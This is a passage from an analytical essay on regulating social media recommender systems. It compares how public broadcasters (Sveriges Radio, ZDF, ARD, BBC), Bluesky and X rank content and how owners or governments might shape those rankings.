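That is a good reply about the remedy, but officials still had to decide which subjects were harmful before they could find a breach. The DSA's list of risks includes effects on public debate. A government could call the recycling rumour a risk to public debate, and then say the same of an accurate report that the council was sending recycling to landfill. Independent courts and published reasons make this less likely in the EU, but not every country that copies the law will have them.

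Rules on signals, defaults, time limits and disclosure are the safest for free speech because officials can enforce them without judging individual posts. But they also do the least for outsiders, such as a referee humiliated in a clip. To protect the referee without also demoting a clip of an official taking a bribe, someone has to look at both clips and decide which humiliation serves the public. A legislature can leave that decision to the company, which has an incentive to increase engagement, or to officials, who may be the subjects of such clips. A court applying a narrow harassment or privacy law is better for individual cases, although it will usually act after most viewers have seen the post.

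### Compliance on paper

A company can also produce every document a law requires without changing its ranking. The Commission's investigators said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but hadn't analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. Meta offered an alternative feed without profiling, but its apps switched people back to the personalised version when they reopened the apps. Few people may use an alternative feed even if it stays switched on, since hardly anyone uses the controls that platforms already offer.

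Regulators and courts can respond by testing what users get. After the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, an Amsterdam court ordered the company in October 2025 to preserve users' choice of feed. In the TikTok case, officials told journalists that they had enough information without access to the exact algorithm. They keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't tune a feed to pass the tests.

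Secret tests are a reasonable defence against Goodhart's law, but they leave an honest company unsure how much repetition is too much. The Commission could publish the standard and keep only the test accounts secret. The standard might require, for example, that after a user rejects a subject three times, videos about it make up no more than 2% of that user's feed for the next month. TikTok's engineers could build a constraint to meet that, and its managers couldn't relax it when a launch was expected to increase viewing time.

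## Do recommenders with other owners or missions rank differently?

Regulators who want to change a feed have to overcome the company's incentive to raise engagement, which critics often blame on shareholders. If the critics are right, the incentive should be weaker at public broadcasters, which have no shareholders, and at companies whose owners are willing to earn less. Any comparison with Meta is rough, because these organisations also differ from it in size, funding and the content they show.

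### Editors' scores at Sveriges Radio

Sveriges Radio, Sweden's national public radio broadcaster, orders its news by editors' judgments. Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, described the system while he was head of digital news development there. Reporters file stories as audio clips of one or two minutes, and an editor gives each clip three ratings before publication:

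- the size of the news, which can be extraordinary, large, standard or light
- its public-service value, such as whether the reporter went to the scene, covered a neglected area or spoke to the people affected
- its life span, which can be short, standard or long

The system converts the ratings into a score that starts falling as soon as the clip goes out. A major story might start with 25 points. If it lost 4 points an hour (a rate invented for this example), it would have 13 after three hours, and a new story with 15 points would rank above it. Zachrison doesn't give the weights behind the points. In September 2020, the broadcaster's local newsrooms began letting the system order their playlists automatically.

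The score doesn't include any prediction of what a listener will do, so a report doesn't rank higher because it is likely to provoke replies. But one of the public-service criteria is whether the reporting conveys strong emotions, which engagement rankings also tend to reward. Editors also rated most clips "standard", so the order of those clips depends mainly on how new they are.

The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) reports that, among 32,600 clips analysed, those that editors rated highly for both news value and public-service value had 30–40% more listening. The ratings also determine a clip's position, and people listen more to clips near the top, so the difference may not mean that listeners want what editors value. To separate the two effects, the broadcaster would have to put some clips in random positions.

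The ratings also changed what reporters produced. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on observation at Sveriges Radio between 2018 and 2023, found that this change mattered more than the sorting itself. Reporters spent less time at their desks and recorded more sound that conveyed a sense of place, because such work earned higher ratings. Authors on social media respond to incentives in much the same way when they write posts to attract replies.

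### Measuring variety at ZDF and ARD

The German broadcaster ZDF names its legal public-service remit as the main driver of its work on recommendations in *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022). It still measures clicks and viewing, but Grün (2023), in *Personalization@ZDF*, lists four further measures:

- coverage, or how much of the catalogue the system recommends
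- novelty, or how often it recommends niche programmes
- diversity, or how varied the recommendations are
- serendipity, or how often they fall outside a viewer's known interests

ZDF explains its algorithms and metrics on a public website. It weights each metric differently depending on where the recommendations appear. Grün reports that forcing different programmes into the recommendations also improved ZDF's business metrics.

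*Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed test by ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster. In spring 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 109,318 users of ARD's streaming service to one of five kinds of recommendation for two weeks. Three were personalised models, including a simple "nearest neighbour" method that finds videos with similar audiences.

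| Recommendations | Click rate | Coverage | Diversity score | Share from the most popular 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 3.87% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

The differences in click rate among the personalised models could be due to chance. But people who got nearest-neighbour recommendations watched an average of 49.7% of each video they started, significantly more than with either of the other two models. This method also had the best coverage and relied least on popular videos, though it had the lowest diversity. ARD could therefore improve engagement and two of its public-value measures together.

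But those measures are a poor substitute for the public interest. Random recommendations scored best on all three, so a broadcaster that pursued only these measures would show people random videos. The editors' list did worst on two, partly because it was short and didn't change during the test. None of the measures would detect harm to someone who appears in a video.

Editors at services without shareholders can also favour entertainment. *Let Me Entertain You* (de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues, 2025) studied 2022 data from one of Germany's largest public streaming services. Entertainment made up 18% of the videos, but 69% of editors' recommendations and 47% of the algorithm's. Information made up 42% of the videos, but 6% of editors' recommendations and 3% of the algorithm's.

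Some of this gap is reasonable, because news clips are short and soon go out of date. By running time, entertainment made up 31% of the catalogue. The editors may also have been following demand, since 66% of clicks after a search went to entertainment. But culture received 18% of clicks after a search and only 4% of clicks on editors' recommendations, so viewers seem to have wanted more culture than the editors offered.

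### Editorial tests and click rates at the BBC

In *Recommenders with values*, BBC staff describe how they build recommenders. Editors test a prototype on difficult material, such as political or distressing stories, and score its recommendations. Data scientists adjust it until the scores reach a set threshold. It must then perform well for several consecutive weeks before the public sees it. The team also writes rules that block some items and move others up or down. In a blog post, the BBC described a rule to increase breadth in its audio app, Sounds, and a plan to keep content about rival sports teams out of the same set of recommendations.

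Once a recommender was live, though, the BBC judged it by how often people clicked. Staff called this naive, but they had no established measure of whether recommendations were impartial or helped people learn. *The personalisation dilemma in public service media* (2025), from the Responsible Innovation Centre for Public Media Futures, still lists such measures as a research gap. The BBC therefore has the same measurement problem as a commercial ranking team.

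The BBC makes or commissions the programmes it recommends, so its editors would probably reject the clip mocking the football referee before a recommender could rank it. A social media company can't check billions of posts this way. If iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, does less harm than Instagram, the reason may therefore be its content rather than its owner or its ranking.

### Public ownership with and without advertising

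British television allows a fairer comparison because several broadcasters with public-service obligations run similar streaming services in the same market. In *Behind the Screen*, Benest, Birchall and colleagues (2025) looked for programmes about the arts, international issues and religion among the 100 most prominent on each service's homepage. The last column shows the share of each service's programmes on these subjects that made the top 100.

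| Service | Owner | Main funding | In the top 100 | Share of its programmes on these subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC iPlayer | Public | Licence fee | 20 | 3% |
| Channel 4 | Public | Advertising | 5 | 2% |
| Channel 5 | Private | Advertising | 4 | 2% |
| ITVX | Private | Advertising | 0 | 0% |

Channel 4 has no shareholders, yet its result is almost the same as Channel 5's. This suggests that reliance on advertising matters more than ownership, though four services are too few to settle the question. ITVX had about as many of these programmes as Channel 4 but featured none of them prominently. An ITV executive said that ITVX wasn't a public service platform (Bolton, 2025, *Public service streaming platforms should promote public service content. Why don’t they?*).

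iPlayer's lead looks much smaller in the last column because it has far more of these programmes to promote. But the BBC has them partly because of its mission and funding, so adjusting for the size of the catalogue may hide some of the effect that the comparison is meant to find.

Personalisation also weakened the effect of the BBC editors' choices. The figure of 20 comes from an iPlayer homepage that editors had arranged, with no viewing history. The researchers also created an account that watched only programmes the homepage promoted, two a week for three months. The account's top 100 then contained only nine programmes on these subjects. Accounts that watched arts, international or religious programmes saw more than 20. This is a single test, but it shows that a public broadcaster's algorithm can narrow what people see even when they follow its editors' suggestions.

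### Why broadcasters want large audiences

Public broadcasters have no shareholders, but they still have a reason to pursue engagement, because they need large audiences to justify their funding. The BBC's director general, Matt Brittin, told MPs in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the BBC reaches 94% of UK adults every week, and presented this as part of the case for the BBC. He also said the BBC would have to stop making some very popular programmes because others were more popular.

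Pressure to attract audiences directly affects public broadcasters' recommenders. Videnova's *Datalab representing machine learning in the BBC* presented an early trial of personalised recommendations as a way to help raise the BBC's weekly online reach among younger people from 55% to 90%. The University of Leeds' *Public service broadcasters face unprecedented challenges and must adapt to survive* reports that broadcasters are favouring drama, entertainment and documentaries over news and current affairs to get clicks. According to The Fix, Sveriges Radio's overall goal in every use of AI is to grow its audience.

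This evidence counts heavily against blaming shareholders alone. Still, a target for reach creates a different incentive from a target for time spent. Suppose one recommender gets a keen viewer to watch five more hours a week, and another gets ten people who never use the service to watch half an hour a week each. Both add five hours of viewing, but only the second increases reach. An advertising business might earn about the same from either, while a broadcaster with a reach target would prefer the second.

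The contrast with commercial platforms is weaker than this example suggests, because Meta also reports the number of people who use its services to investors, rather than the hours they spend. Broadcasters don't always emphasize reach, either. In late 2025, YouTube reached more than 51 million people in the UK and the BBC reached up to 50.8 million, based on people who watched for at least three minutes. The BBC responded that it still led on deeper engagement, according to The Desk's *YouTube surpasses BBC in audience reach metric in U.K* (2026).

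### Bluesky lets users choose the ranking

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can openly weigh other people's interests against profit. In *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), the company objects to secretive, centrally controlled rankings that put engagement above everything else. It instead lets anyone build a feed and lets users choose among them. *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network, reports that 18,352 users had created 39,639 feeds, and that the default feed at the time still showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) calls these custom feeds the first widely used example of outsiders ranking a platform's posts.

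Users who can choose their feed may still choose one that ranks for engagement. The feed with the most likes in the 2024 study was Bluesky's own Discover, which promised trending posts from a person's network. Bluesky later tested a private dislike button to improve Discover (Çıtak, 2025, *Bluesky tests private dislike button to refine feed personalization*). Another feed, called For You, recommends posts that people with similar tastes have liked. Its developer runs it from a gaming PC in a living room, and about 72,000 people use it (Willison, 2026, *Serving the For You feed*), or about 0.16% of Bluesky's 45 million users.

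*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, which Renée DiResta and Jonathan Stray built to let Bluesky users see and change how their feed works. Like other user controls, it doesn't help the referee.

Bluesky also hasn't yet had to support itself. *Atmosphere の経済*, a Japanese blog post by Nighthaven (2026), reports that Bluesky has raised $123 million from investors and employs about 50 people. It carries no advertisements and has no main source of income. It earned more in one day from a T-shirt mocking Zuckerberg than in two years of selling domain names. One plan for raising money is to offer payment tools across its network (EconoTimes, *Bluesky Plans Network-Wide Payment Tools as It Seeks Revenue Beyond Ads*). If Bluesky earned money from payments rather than advertisements, it would have less reason to maximise viewing,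 but its investors will still expect a return.

Masnick, who sits on Bluesky's board, recalls that Twitter also welcomed outside developers at first and later restricted them under commercial pressure. Bluesky would find it harder to restrict developers, because its posts travel over an open protocol and other companies' apps can already display them.

### X's controlling owner

An owner's freedom from market pressure doesn't guarantee a feed that relies less on engagement. Elon Musk controls X, a subsidiary of a larger company, so he is freer than most executives to accept lower profits for other aims. He could decide to protect people like the referee even if advertising revenue fell. But the code X published in August still ranks posts by what users are likely to do, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes. X still sells advertisements, and Musk may want a large audience for reasons other than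 money.

In October, Musk announced that the feed would rely less on likes, reposts and replies, which shows that a controlling owner can decide to change how a feed ranks posts. Whether the change serves the public depends on what the owner chooses to replace those signals with.

### When the owner defines the public interest

An owner who can ignore profit to protect the referee can also do so to protect a friend. If a clip shows an official taking a bribe, and the platform's owner wants a favour from that official, the owner could have the clip labelled as harassment and demoted. A company that ranked only for engagement would have a reason to keep showing the clip, because people want to watch it. Outsiders might not detect the demotion even at X, which publishes its weights but withholds the instructions for labelling posts.

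Governments can put pressure on a public broadcaster through its funding. Brittin told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the BBC had lost £1.2–1.3 billion in licence-fee funding over ten years. He attributed about 60% of this to government policy, including price freezes and the cost of free licences for over-75s, and the rest to fewer households paying. The government will also decide how to fund the BBC in future. This gives ministers considerable leverage, but it doesn't show that they have used it to influence recommendations. Even without an order, executives might avoid promoting programmes that could anger ministers.

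A score for public value could make such interference easier. At Sveriges Radio, the ratings also let managers continuously monitor journalists' work and intervene, according to *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice*. Managers can use this power to get more reporting from neglected towns, but under political pressure they could also use the ratings to push down stories about a minister.

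Sveriges Radio leaves the ratings to local news desks, which makes it harder for one person to change the order everywhere. Outside checks would help too, but Benest and colleagues found that British broadcasters refused to open their systems to researchers, who had to collect the homepages with their own software. If a broadcaster quietly stopped recommending programmes critical of the government, few people outside it would have the data to notice.
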